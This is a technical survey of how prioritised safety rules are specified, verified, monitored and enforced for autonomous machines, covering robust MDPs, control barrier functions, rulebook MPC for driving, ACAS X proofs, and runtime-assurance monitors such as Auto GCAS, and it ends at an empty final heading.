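Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, give an example from a game show. The prizes are a bike and a surfboard. The contestant chooses one pair of dice and then rolls either die of that pair:

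| Pair | Red die | Green die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 "roll again", 2 bike, 1 both prizes | 6 surfboard |
| 2 | 3 "roll again", 2 surfboard, 1 both prizes | 2 both prizes, 2 bike, 2 surfboard |

Because the show is live, the contestant must fix a maximum number of red rolls in advance. This is the rule that must always hold.

Suppose the bike matters most. With pair 1, each red roll wins the bike with probability 1/2 and otherwise allows another roll. Rolling up to N times therefore wins the bike with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, which is 0.75 for two rolls and about 0.999 for ten. A higher limit always gives a better chance, but rolling forever is forbidden, so no strategy is best.

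If the surfboard matters most, the best strategy is to roll the green die of pair 1, which always wins the surfboard and never the bike. Strict priority requires this strategy even though a contestant who chose pair 2 and allowed 20 red rolls before turning to the green die would win the bike in a third of games and miss the surfboard in only about one in 3.1 million.

The same problem arises when a machine retries an action. A cart that tries to open a jammed gate must eventually stop trying, or it could block the aisle for ever. If each attempt works half the time, "maximise the probability of getting through" has no solution, because one more attempt always raises the probability. Ten attempts are enough to satisfy "get through with probability at least 99.9%".

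Berthon and colleagues extend the deletion method to detect such cases. After each goal, their algorithm also deletes states from which the controller cannot both keep the compulsory rule on every run and finish at one of the goals with probability 1. If this removes the starting state, there is no best strategy. The method applies to decision processes without an opponent and to goals that end the run.

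When a controller faces an opponent, knowing the best value does not show that any controller with finite memory can achieve it. In *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, Yamauchi and Tei (2026) describe a game in which the opponent either makes the controller toss a coin, with retries, or lets it go straight to the goal. The best value is 1 in both cases, but the controller can attain it only in the second. Yamauchi and Tei also prove that, for a general class of rules, deciding whether the optimum is attainable is harder than deciding whether a controller can meet a stated target, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. A verifier should therefore ask a manufacturer for a target figure and be wary of a claim that the software "maximises" safety.

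### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the model's probabilities are correct. Some of those probabilities come from trials and others from the measured error rates of detectors. Under strict priority, a small error in one of them can lead to a completely different choice.

Suppose the cart can take two routes. Rule 1 is never to move within two metres of a person, and rule 2 is to arrive on time. The company has much more experience with route A:

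| Route | Trips | Trips that broke rule 1 | Estimated rate | 95% interval | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.05% to 0.18% | 99% |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% | 60% |

Route B has the lower estimated rate of rule 1 breaches, so its late arrivals do not affect the choice. But if its true breach rate is 0.2%, there is still about a one in seven chance of seeing no breaches in a thousand trips. In that case, a cart sent along route B would break rule 1 twice as often as on route A and would also arrive late.

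A robust model uses intervals instead of single estimates, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for detectors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game against "nature", which picks the worst probabilities. Nature would set route A's rate at 0.18% and route B's at 0.37%, so the cart takes route A. More trips on route B would narrow its interval, and this better evidence might reverse the choice.

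The usual interval models can be too pessimistic because they vary each probability separately, even when the real ones are linked. Suppose a cart crosses two slippery stretches, with a 90% to 99% chance of keeping its grip on each. The model's worst case is 90% on both, which gives 81% for the whole trip. But if a heavy load improves grip on one stretch by exactly as much as it reduces it on the other, the true figure never falls below 89%. Modelling such links is computationally demanding, since *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the worst case is NP-hard for general sets of probabilities.

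In a lexicographic game, the value calculated for rule 2 is not a worst-case guarantee, because the opponent first minimizes the probability that rule 1 is kept and considers rule 2 only among the moves that hurt rule 1 most. Suppose that, against a given strategy, the opponent can produce either (0.90, 0.80) or (0.95, 0.10), where each pair gives the probabilities of keeping rules 1 and 2. The opponent picks the first because 0.90 is lower than 0.95, so the calculated result is (0.90, 0.80). If the second occurs instead, the machine keeps rule 2 only 10% of the time. A verifier who needs a worst-case guarantee for rule 2 has to calculate it separately.

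Tools now exist for checking ordered objectives and for handling uncertain probabilities. The release notes of Storm (2022) list lexicographic checking of several objectives as a new feature. Version 1.12.0, which Storm (2026) announced in March, added checks for Markov chains with interval probabilities. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that both PRISM and Storm can efficiently compute the strategy with the best worst-case result for Markov decision processes with interval probabilities.

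Other recent work handles several objectives without a strict order. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (Monir and Soudjani, 2026) looks for a strategy that brings every objective within a chosen range of its target, and tests this on models of a recycling robot and an electric car's battery.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) presents a method that keeps several actions available in each state while guaranteeing a specification for every probability within the intervals. The method worked on models with hundreds of thousands of states. A designer could use it to guarantee a minimum for rule 1 and let the lower rules choose among the remaining actions. However, it keeps as many actions as possible regardless of which ones the lower rules require, so it may discard the only action that would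 have satisfied rule 2.

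## Ordered rules for vehicles in motion

The probabilistic methods work through a finite list of states, but a moving vehicle's speed and its distance from a person can take any value in a range. Rounding the cart's distance from one person to the nearest centimetre up to 20 metres, and its speed to the nearest centimetre per second up to 2 m/s, would give about 400,000 combinations. A proof about the rounded values would still not cover the values in between.

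Engineers can instead limit the controls at each moment so that the vehicle stays in a safe set, use an optimiser to weigh rule violations over the next few seconds, or prove a theorem about the equations of motion.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b gives each state x a number that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For the cart, b could be the distance to a person minus two metres. Suppose the vehicle moves according to the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control. The controller may use only those controls for which

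ḃ(x, u) + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḃ is the rate at which b changes under that control, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. b may fall quickly far from the boundary, but only slowly near it and not at all on it.

If the designer sets α(b) = b and the person stands still, the cart may approach at up to 3 m/s when it is 5 metres away and at up to 1 m/s when it is 3 metres away.

This version assumes that the controller sets the speed directly. Most vehicles' controllers set acceleration instead, which does not appear in ḃ. For these vehicles, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues apply the condition twice in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They define ψ = ḃ + α(b) and require ψ̇ + α(ψ) ≥ 0, where the second α may differ from the first. If both functions return their input unchanged, the cart's acceleration can be at most b − 2v, where v is its speed. A cart 5 metres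 from a person and moving at 2 m/s must therefore brake at 1 m/s² or harder.

The method relies on a theorem that the vehicle never leaves the safe set if it starts there (and, in the second version, also starts with ψ ≥ 0) and a continuous control satisfies the inequality at every instant. This guarantee requires the equations to describe the motion correctly, including the person's.

Real controllers do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Xiao and colleagues check the inequality at the start of each time step and hold the control constant until the next step. With α(b) = 20b, a cart 5 cm outside the two-metre line may approach it at up to 1 m/s. If the next check comes 0.1 seconds later, a cart moving at that speed will have travelled 10 cm and crossed the line.

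The inequality may also be impossible to satisfy with any available control. If the cart in the earlier example can brake at only 0.8 m/s², it cannot reach the required 1 m/s². It could still stop in 2.5 metres, which is less than the 3 metres it has, so there may be no way to satisfy the inequality even when the cart could avoid breaking the rule. A different choice of α might solve this.

The inequality also requires b to be smooth, but the distance between two rectangular vehicles is not smooth. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each rectangle with equal disks and keep one vehicle's disks apart from the other's. For a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, a single disk needs a radius of 2.46 metres and extends almost 1.5 metres beyond each side. Three disks need a radius of only 1.25 metres each, so the car can fit through narrower gaps.

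### Relaxing the least important rules first

When no control satisfies the inequalities for all the rules, Xiao and colleagues relax the rules in order of priority. Their algorithm groups the rules into classes and tries each possible set of classes to relax. With three classes, the sequence is:

1. none
2. low
3. middle
4. low and middle
5. high
6. high and low
7. high and middle
8. all three

The algorithm stops at the first set for which it finds a complete trajectory. The order in which it tries the sets matches a strict order between kept and broken classes, but within the relaxed classes the optimiser minimises a weighted sum of squared violations, which allows trade-offs.

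Each optimisation step usually took less than 0.01 seconds in the 2021 tests, but N classes can require up to 2ᴺ attempts. Every attempt covers the whole trajectory, so the planner also needs a forecast of everyone else's movements over that time.

Xiao and colleagues tried the method in three simulated scenarios with eight rules. In one, the car could not keep the required clearance from both a moving vehicle and a parked one, because the clearance grows with speed. The algorithm relaxed only the lowest-priority rule, the minimum speed limit, so the car slowed down and obeyed the other seven.

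In another scenario, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle. Relaxing the minimum speed rule was again enough, and the car stopped behind the vehicle. No trajectory was better by the paper's definition, but the researchers thought stopping might not be desirable, so they also relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort, and the car drove round.

The algorithm had followed its priority order correctly, but under that order no delay, however long, could justify crossing a lane line. The researchers overrode the order, so a verifier who sees only the final trajectory might wrongly think the order had produced it.

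### Penalties graded by priority

Model predictive control avoids the search through sets of rules. The controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, published in July, use this approach for a rulebook. Their controller plans 3 seconds ahead, ten times a second, and sorts nine families of rules into four tiers:

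| Tier | Rules | Weight on squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Following distance | 1 |

Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. The optimiser may break any rule in the table if the total penalty is low enough.

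Hajieghrary and colleagues state that the weights do not impose a strict order. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s for one step carries a penalty of 100,000 points, while coming 3 cm too close to the road edge carries a penalty of 90,000. The optimiser would therefore reduce a safety margin by 3 cm to avoid speeding, although safety ranks higher.

The collision rule is also crude. It requires the centres of two vehicles to be at least 3 metres apart, but two 4.5-metre-long cars, one behind the other, touch when their centres are 4.5 metres apart. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives long vehicles too little protection.

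On a workstation, the controller's median planning time was 28 milliseconds, but the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds, far too long for a car that needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest plan took 104 milliseconds, because the solver finishes its current iteration before stopping. About 12% of plans reached the limit, and for these the controller used the best unfinished plan.

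An unfinished plan may be physically impossible. In the worst case, the next position in the plan was 15.5 metres from where the chosen controls would take the car. The controller therefore recalculates the next position from the controls before moving, which makes the movement possible according to the vehicle model but not necessarily safe.

The researchers ran the controller in simulation on 150 scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and compared it with a replay of the human drivers. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, average compliance was 93.6% for the controller and 93.7% for the humans. The controller's compliance was lower on some important rules, by 2.9 percentage points on avoiding surfaces that cars cannot cross, 2.3 on speed limits and 2.1 on staying on drivable surfaces.

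Replacing the graded weights with a weight of 10,000 for all four tiers widened the gap between the controller and the humans on the 16 rules from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising all four weights to 100 million widened it further, to 1.03 points, so penalising every violation more heavily did not help.

Solving for one priority level at a time would respect the order more closely, but an optimiser that works only on the top rule may stop at a local optimum that rules out good solutions for the lower rules. Driving problems have many local optima, where every small change makes the plan worse even though a very different plan would be better.

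Penlington and colleagues compared this approach with their method of gradually separating the weights. In simulations of a vehicle cutting in ahead of a traffic jam, their method found the better plan in 13 of 15 variants, usually by changing lane. The level-by-level planner stayed behind the traffic every time. In one of the other two variants, their method let the cutting-in vehicle push the car onto the shoulder. They prove only that their method approaches points where no small change improves the top rule, so it may also miss the best plan.

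### What goes into a compliance figure

Hajieghrary and colleagues used a rulebook of 25 rules for scoring, four of which reveal little about whether the car drives well. The rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the software never counts as broken, so every controller scores 100% on them. The rules on path tracking and route adherence measure how closely the car follows the recorded human drive. The human scores 100% on these by definition, and a car that takes a different but equally safe path loses points.

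The published results for each rule give these averages:

| Rules counted | Controller | Human replay | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 93.4% | 94.4% | −1.0 |
| Without the placeholders | 92.8% | 93.9% | −1.1 |
| Without the placeholders or the similarity rules | 93.0% | 93.3% | −0.3 |

The placeholders raise both averages, and the similarity rules account for most of the controller's apparent disadvantage. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore recommend reporting similarity separately.

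Every moment when a rule does not apply also counts as compliance in these figures. A car that is near a stop sign for 1% of a drive and ignores it still scores 99% on that rule. The controller scored 98.8% on stop signs even though its optimiser has no stop-sign rule. The optimiser also lacks eleven other rules, including yielding at crosswalks. Judging a compliance figure therefore requires knowing how often each rule applied and how often the car broke it when it did.

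### Proofs about decisions and motion together

A hybrid model combines discrete decisions, such as "start braking", with differential equations for the motion between them.

Suppose the cart brakes at B metres per second squared, and d is its distance from the two-metre line around a person who stands still. The cart can stop in time if d ≥ v²/2B. While it brakes, both sides of this inequality fall at the rate v, so it remains true until the cart stops. If the controller makes a decision every T seconds, it may keep its current speed only when

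d ≥ vT + v²/2B

At 2 m/s, with B = 1 and T = 0.1, this distance is 2.2 metres. Unlike the barrier theorem, the argument accounts for the time between decisions.

In differential dynamic logic, the result is [(decide; move)*] safe, which means the cart is safe after any number of rounds of deciding and moving. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof.

### The ACAS X aircraft system

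The largest historical example is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed. It advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft is too close. Its designers calculated a score for each piece of advice in a huge table of situations. They used weights to express the order of importance, giving a near collision a large penalty and disturbing the pilot a small one.

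In work published between 2015 and 2017, researchers used KeYmaera X to prove conditions under which advice to the pilot prevents a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They assumed that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity and that the pilot responds within a set time. They then checked a development version of ACAS X against these conditions at all 648 billion points in its table, which took a computer cluster about eight days.

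The researchers counted a point as a counterexample if ACAS X's advice failed the condition and some other advice passed. For a single rule, this is the "least bad option" test used on ethical governors. The first advice failed in about 15 billion of the 196 billion situations with no earlier advice. Many of these failures were harmless because ACAS X could still correct the advice in time. When the researchers allowed for one later correction and checked the whole table, they found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

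In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 600 feet above it, was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They were 20 seconds from their closest point. If both had continued, the first would have climbed 660 feet and the other descended 500, so the first would have climbed past the other and been 560 feet above it. ACAS X advised the first aircraft's pilot not to climb. If the pilot levelled off immediately and received no further advice, the other aircraft would come down to about 100 feet above, a near collision. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was changing it for a later version.

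A counterexample does not always mean danger, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A table without counterexamples would not have proved ACAS X safe either, because the comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and covered only the points in the table, while the real system interpolates between those points.

Later work removed the assumption of constant velocity. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They prove that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The other aircraft's acceleration must have a known limit, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a much more agile aircraft. The proof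 does not show that ACAS X recommends the right manoeuvre, and they consider direct verification of the system infeasible because it would involve at least half a trillion cases.

### A 2026 proof for Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) covers Autoware's trajectory follower, the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. Ishii first modeled the follower in detail, but the model's trigonometric functions made proofs difficult, so Ishii used a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. Using KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that the simplified vehicle stays close to the planned path and can reach its target point.

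Ishii connected the proof to the actual software by recording Autoware driving in two simulators and checking whether each run stayed within the model's limits. The software came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target points and within 0.8 m/s of the planned speed, so a planner that must keep the car two metres from people should aim for at least 2.4 metres. The proof does not cover collision avoidance, so a car that accurately follows a planned path through a pedestrian still satisfies the proved property.

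Other researchers are trying to narrow the gap between model and code. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) joins a proof about a controller written in Java to one about continuous motion, using the example of a car approaching a stop sign. It lets each part use an existing theorem prover. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to automate proofs in KeYmaera X, which should reduce the labour.

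### Traffic law and other drivers' movements

Many of the rules that a moving car must follow come from traffic law. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff translated some motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into the language of a theorem prover. They argued that a car proved always to obey the rules could not be held responsible for a collision. That conclusion depends on whether a court accepts the translation and whether the translated rules include the rule at issue.

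Exceptions make the translation harder. German drivers must normally keep right, but *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) lists several exceptions, including one for dense traffic and one that lets drivers choose their lane in built-up areas. A map can show whether a vehicle is in a built-up area. For "dense traffic", the paper reports finding no density figure that an autonomous vehicle could use, so a designer has to choose one, and that choice determines when the exception applies.

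A planner also has to predict whether a manoeuvre will break a rule. Reachability analysis does this by calculating every position a vehicle could occupy within a given time. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to check a two-second rule, under which the car must not reach the vehicle ahead within two seconds if both keep their current speeds.

In their example, a car travelling at 5 m/s must choose between two lanes, each with another vehicle 5.5 metres ahead. The vehicle in the left lane is also moving at 5 m/s, so the gap stays the same and the lane passes the check. The vehicle in the right lane is moving at 2 m/s, so the car would reach it in 1.8 seconds and the lane fails.

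Each check takes less than a millisecond, but it assumes that other vehicles keep their current acceleration. If the vehicle in the left lane braked at 4 m/s² and the car did not react, the two would collide after about 1.7 seconds. A stricter analysis would cover every level of braking the other driver could use, but the car would then reject more manoeuvres. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to make a language model's driving decisions safer.

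Even a strict analysis must assume some limit on what other road users will do. Althoff and colleagues argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that a vehicle's compliance with traffic rules can be fully controlled unless other road users break them. Assuming that others follow the rules is a reasonable basis for assigning legal responsibility, but a weaker one for preventing injuries, because pedestrians and drivers often break them.

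### What each method assumes

| Method | Vehicle's motion | Other road users | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions | Equations must be correct | Movements known or limited | A solution at every step | Proof for the rules not relaxed, if the inequality also holds between checks |
| Graded penalties | Approximate model, corrected by frequent replanning | Constant velocity, in the 2026 controller | Usually short, but occasionally several seconds without a limit | Good behaviour in tests |
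| Hybrid proof | Any motion the model allows | Any behaviour within stated limits | Mostly before the vehicle is used | Proof about the model |
| Reachability | Any motion in the calculated set | One forecast, or every permitted movement | Under a millisecond per check in *MakSafe* | Proof for the movements included |

An engineer can use different methods for different priorities. The cart could choose its plans with graded penalties but reject any plan that fails the proved stopping-distance condition. The rule about people would then be proved, under the proof's assumptions, while the rules about goods, aisles and punctuality would only be tested. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their controller would need a certified safety mechanism of this general kind before anyone could make a formal safety claim for it.

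## Monitoring and enforcing ordered rules during operation

A proof about the warehouse cart relies on assumptions that a wet floor or a worker behind a rack can break, so engineers also monitor and enforce the rules while the cart is running. Ordering the rules by priority complicates both tasks. A trace may record that the cart left its aisle but not whether a more important rule required it to, and software that enforces one rule can make the cart break a more important one.

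### What a monitor can decide

The form of a rule determines which of a monitor's three verdicts (kept, broken or not yet known) it can ever receive.

| Rule | Can the verdict become "kept"? | Can it become "broken"? |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive within two metres of a person | No | Yes, at the first breach |
| Deliver this box at some point | Yes, on delivery | No |
| Deliver this box by noon | Yes, on delivery | Yes, at noon |
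| After every order, set off eventually | No | No |

Monitoring the last rule is useful only if the rule has a deadline or the run has an agreed end, such as the end of a shift, after which events no longer count.

Quantitative robustness measures how close the cart came to breaking a rule, which none of these verdicts shows. It replaces true and false with a margin. For "the nearest person is at least two metres away", the margin at any moment is the distance minus two metres. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. The run kept the rule if the result is positive and broke it if the result is negative. If the cart must always keep this distance and passes three people at 5, 3.5 and 2.1 metres, the run's robustness is 0.1 metres.

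The smallest margin can only fall as the run continues, so a positive value in the middle of a shift still means "not yet known". A positive value may also give no warning of a violation. In the earlier trace, the margin went from 5 metres to −0.5 metres in one second when the worker stepped out from behind the rack. If sensor error can put the measured distance off by 0.3 metres, any margin between −0.3 and 0.3 metres also leaves the verdict open. A missed detection can make the margin meaningless.

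Xiao and colleagues based their violation scores on robustness, but the scores ignore the margin by which a run satisfies a rule. To score pedestrian clearance, they divide the shortfall by the largest clearance the rule can require and square the result. They then take the worst moment for each pedestrian, average over all the pedestrians and take the square root. If there is only one pedestrian and the worst shortfall is half the largest required clearance, the score is 0.5. If three other pedestrians stand at a safe distance, the same near miss scores 0.25. This doesn't affect a comparison of two trajectories in the same scene, but if a company compared scores across its fleet, near misses on busy streets would look milder than they were.

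### Why one trace cannot justify a breach

Suppose the trace shows the cart swerving 40 centimetres out of its aisle to pass a kneeling worker. A monitor for the aisle rule correctly reports a violation, but the positions and speeds in the trace don't show whether the cart followed its priorities. If the floor was wet and the cart could not have stopped in time, swerving was right because it protected the worker. If the floor was dry, the cart could have stopped and waited, breaking only the less important punctuality rule.

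Xiao and colleagues count a trajectory as satisfying the ordered rules if no better trajectory exists from the same starting state. Checking this therefore requires knowing what else the cart could have done.

Judging whether a breach was avoidable also requires choosing when to start the comparison. When the cart swerved on the wet floor, it had no better option. Ten seconds earlier it could have slowed down, so an investigator who starts the comparison then would call the same breach avoidable.

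If the controller logs every candidate plan with its predicted violation scores, a monitor can check immediately during operation whether any candidate scored better than the chosen one. This check misses better plans that the planner never generated, and it relies on the predictions being correct.

### Searching for a better trajectory

The pass/fail test that Xiao and colleagues published in 2021 looks beyond the logged candidates. It works on a finished trajectory:

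1. Calculate the violation score for every rule. If all the scores are zero, the trajectory passes.
2. Otherwise, find the most important class of rules that it broke.
3. Hold every class above that one as a strict constraint, and let an optimiser relax different combinations of the remaining classes.
4. If the optimiser finds a better trajectory, the original fails. If it finds none, the original passes.

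They tried the test on three simulated scenes, each with a hand-drawn trajectory. Every scene had a moving vehicle and at least one parked vehicle and one pedestrian.

| Scene | Scores of the drawn trajectory | Scores of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| 2 | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, moving-vehicle clearance 0.22, lane keeping 0.23 | Lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
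| 3 | Moving-vehicle clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.025 | Lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

All three drawn trajectories failed. In the third scene, the alternative strays slightly further from its lane and drives far too slowly, but it removes a clearance violation of 0.01. It is better because clearance ranks above the other two rules.

The evidence for a fail is the better trajectory, which anyone can inspect. It depends, however, on the vehicle model and on the assumption that other road users would have moved as they did. If the car had braked earlier, for example, the driver behind might have changed lanes.

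A pass is much weaker, because it shows only that this optimiser found nothing better. The optimiser chooses the controls one short time step at a time, so an early choice can lead to an avoidable dead end. It favours the middle of the car's original lane, which makes it less likely to find a route far from there. The disks that represent vehicles also rule out some gaps that the car could fit through. None of the three published tests ended in a pass, so they don't show how often the search misses a better trajectory.

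To prove that no better trajectory existed, a verifier needs a lower bound on the violation any trajectory would incur. This bound sometimes follows from simple physics. If a cart needs 3 metres to stop and a box lands 2 metres ahead in an aisle too narrow for swerving, no trajectory avoids the box.

The test also relies on hindsight, because the optimiser is given everyone's movements in advance. Xiao and colleagues built a second controller that could sense only 20 metres around the car, and compared the two on slightly altered versions of the first two scenes. On minimum speed, the controller with limited sensing scored 0.622 against 0.441 in the first scene, and 0.722 against 0.528 in the second. Both of its drives would fail the pass/fail test, even if it had made the best use of what it could sense. An investigator judging the controller's decision rather than the outcome should restrict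 the search to the information available to the car at the time.

The search is too slow to use during operation, so it can only be used to investigate events afterwards. Each attempt needed about 400 optimisations of about 0.04 seconds each, or 16 seconds in total, and each scene took two or three attempts.

### Taking over from an unverified controller

Enforcement has to work much faster, and it has to start before a rule is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. The main controller may be a neural network, a person or anything else that nobody can fully verify. A monitor watches the machine, and a switch can transfer control to a simple, verified fallback, such as braking to a stop.

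The monitor must act before the machine breaks a rule. A car travelling towards a wall at 100 mph from two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

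The proof that this works does not depend on the main controller, so a company can replace that controller without redoing the proof. The argument starts from a state where the fallback can keep the rule. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the rule after the main controller's next command. If it could, the monitor allows the command, and the machine reaches another state from which the fallback works. If it could not, the fallback takes over at once, from a state where it is known to succeed. Repeating this argument at each step covers runs of any length.

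The argument does depend on the monitor's model of the machine. Take a robot that travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 0.2 seconds to react. It covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres before braking and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. The fallback must therefore take over when the obstacle is at least 12 metres away. Changing one assumption at a time gives these distances:

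| Changed assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 s | 13 m |
| The main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 12.9 m |
| The robot must stop 2 m short of the obstacle | 14 m |
| The delay is 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 15.5 m |
| The floor is wet and braking falls to 2.5 m/s² | 22 m |
| The robot travels at 20 m/s | 44 m |

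Together, a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking of 4 m/s², a person walking towards the robot and a required gap of two metres increase the distance to 24.3 metres, about twice the original figure.

A monitor with correct logic can still fail badly if its numbers are wrong. If the robot switches at 12 metres but its worn brakes slow it at only 4 m/s², it reaches the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. On the wet floor it arrives at 7.1 m/s. An engineer could base the monitor on the worst plausible values, but the robot would then stop for obstacles it could easily have avoided, and its operators might be tempted to switch the monitor off.

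When a machine's motion is too complicated for a formula, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. This handles new obstacles easily, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the forecast becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. Checking the simulation only at sampled moments can also miss a brief breach between them.

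The designer must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If the main controller regains control as soon as the robot is in the safe set, it may drive at the obstacle again, and the robot will lurch between driving and braking. A latched switch prevents this by keeping the fallback in control until a stated condition holds, such as a clear path or an operator's approval.

### Several monitors and one set of controls

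A single fallback can enforce one rule, or a few rules that require the same response. With ordered rules, two monitors may trigger opposite manoeuvres at once. For example, an aircraft might have to descend to avoid another aircraft and climb to avoid a hill.

The current edition of ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, dates from 2021 and is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. A design with several monitors must include an arbitrator that resolves their conflicting recommendations, and a design with several fallbacks must have a priority scheme for choosing between them. Exactly one source may command the aircraft at any time. ASTM leaves the priorities to the designer, suggesting only that the scheme could select the fallback with the lowest-risk outcome.

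NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) ranks human safety above preventing property damage, and preventing property damage above completing the mission, according to *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. Separate monitors cover hazards such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the task with the highest consequence. In some circumstances it may let an uncrewed aircraft be destroyed to avoid hitting a piloted one.

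Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one "mother of all" monitor because simple ones are more robust and easier to verify (*Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, slides, about 2020). In their design, each collision monitor sends the Moral Compass a type of manoeuvre and its consequence. If no monitor needs control, the aircraft follows its mission. This reduces the tie problem of strict priority, because a monitor that has not reached its threshold does not request control, however slightly the risks differ.

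But an arbitrator that selects the monitor with the highest consequence does not always follow a lexicographic order. Suppose that turning left or right would avoid another aircraft equally well, but the left turn leads out of the permitted airspace. Under a lexicographic order, the airspace rule breaks the tie and the aircraft turns right. If the arbitrator just hands control to the collision monitor, the aircraft may turn left, because the lower-priority airspace rule no longer applies. To follow the full order, the arbitrator would need a list of every manoeuvre each monitor can accept, which it could then narrow one rule at a time.

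*ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on it, explains that the main controller may operate only where both a monitor and a suitable fallback are available. The standard's formula for this region combines the areas that all the monitors cover, does the same for the fallbacks, and takes the overlap. If each monitor and fallback deals with only one hazard, that overlap can be too large, because it would include places where the cart can detect people but can only protect goods. A verifier should match monitors with fallbacks for each rule separately before combining the results.

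### The record of Auto GCAS

When NASA described EVAA, around 2020 and 2021, the software was flying avoidance manoeuvres in a simulator and flight tests were still to come. A related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot is the unverified controller, has been used in service. The US Air Force fitted it to its F-16 fighters in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 received it in late 2019.

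Auto GCAS predicts escape manoeuvres, compares them with a digital map of the terrain and takes over at the last possible moment. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

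Hook and Skoog credited Auto GCAS with saving nine lives. NASA's slightly later account gives ten pilots, with another case under review. This is strong evidence that a simple monitor can save people from the failure of a much more capable controller. These counts do not give a failure rate, which would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. They also do not test the Moral Compass, because Auto GCAS protects against one hazard and has no conflicts between monitors to resolve.

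The late takeover is deliberate. ASTM's appendix on ground-collision systems explains that pilots regard an overcautious monitor as a nuisance because it interferes with the mission, but that one with too little margin may let a system error lead to a violation.

Engineers disagree about how much a good monitor should reduce the assurance required of the function it monitors. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance for functions that are hard to certify, though designers should not use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that the monitored function keep all its usual assurance obligations, because it may interact with the monitor in unforeseen ways. Their position is safer for ordered rules because most monitors cover only the highest-priority rules, and the lower ones depend on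 the main controller.

### Enforcing rules with exceptions

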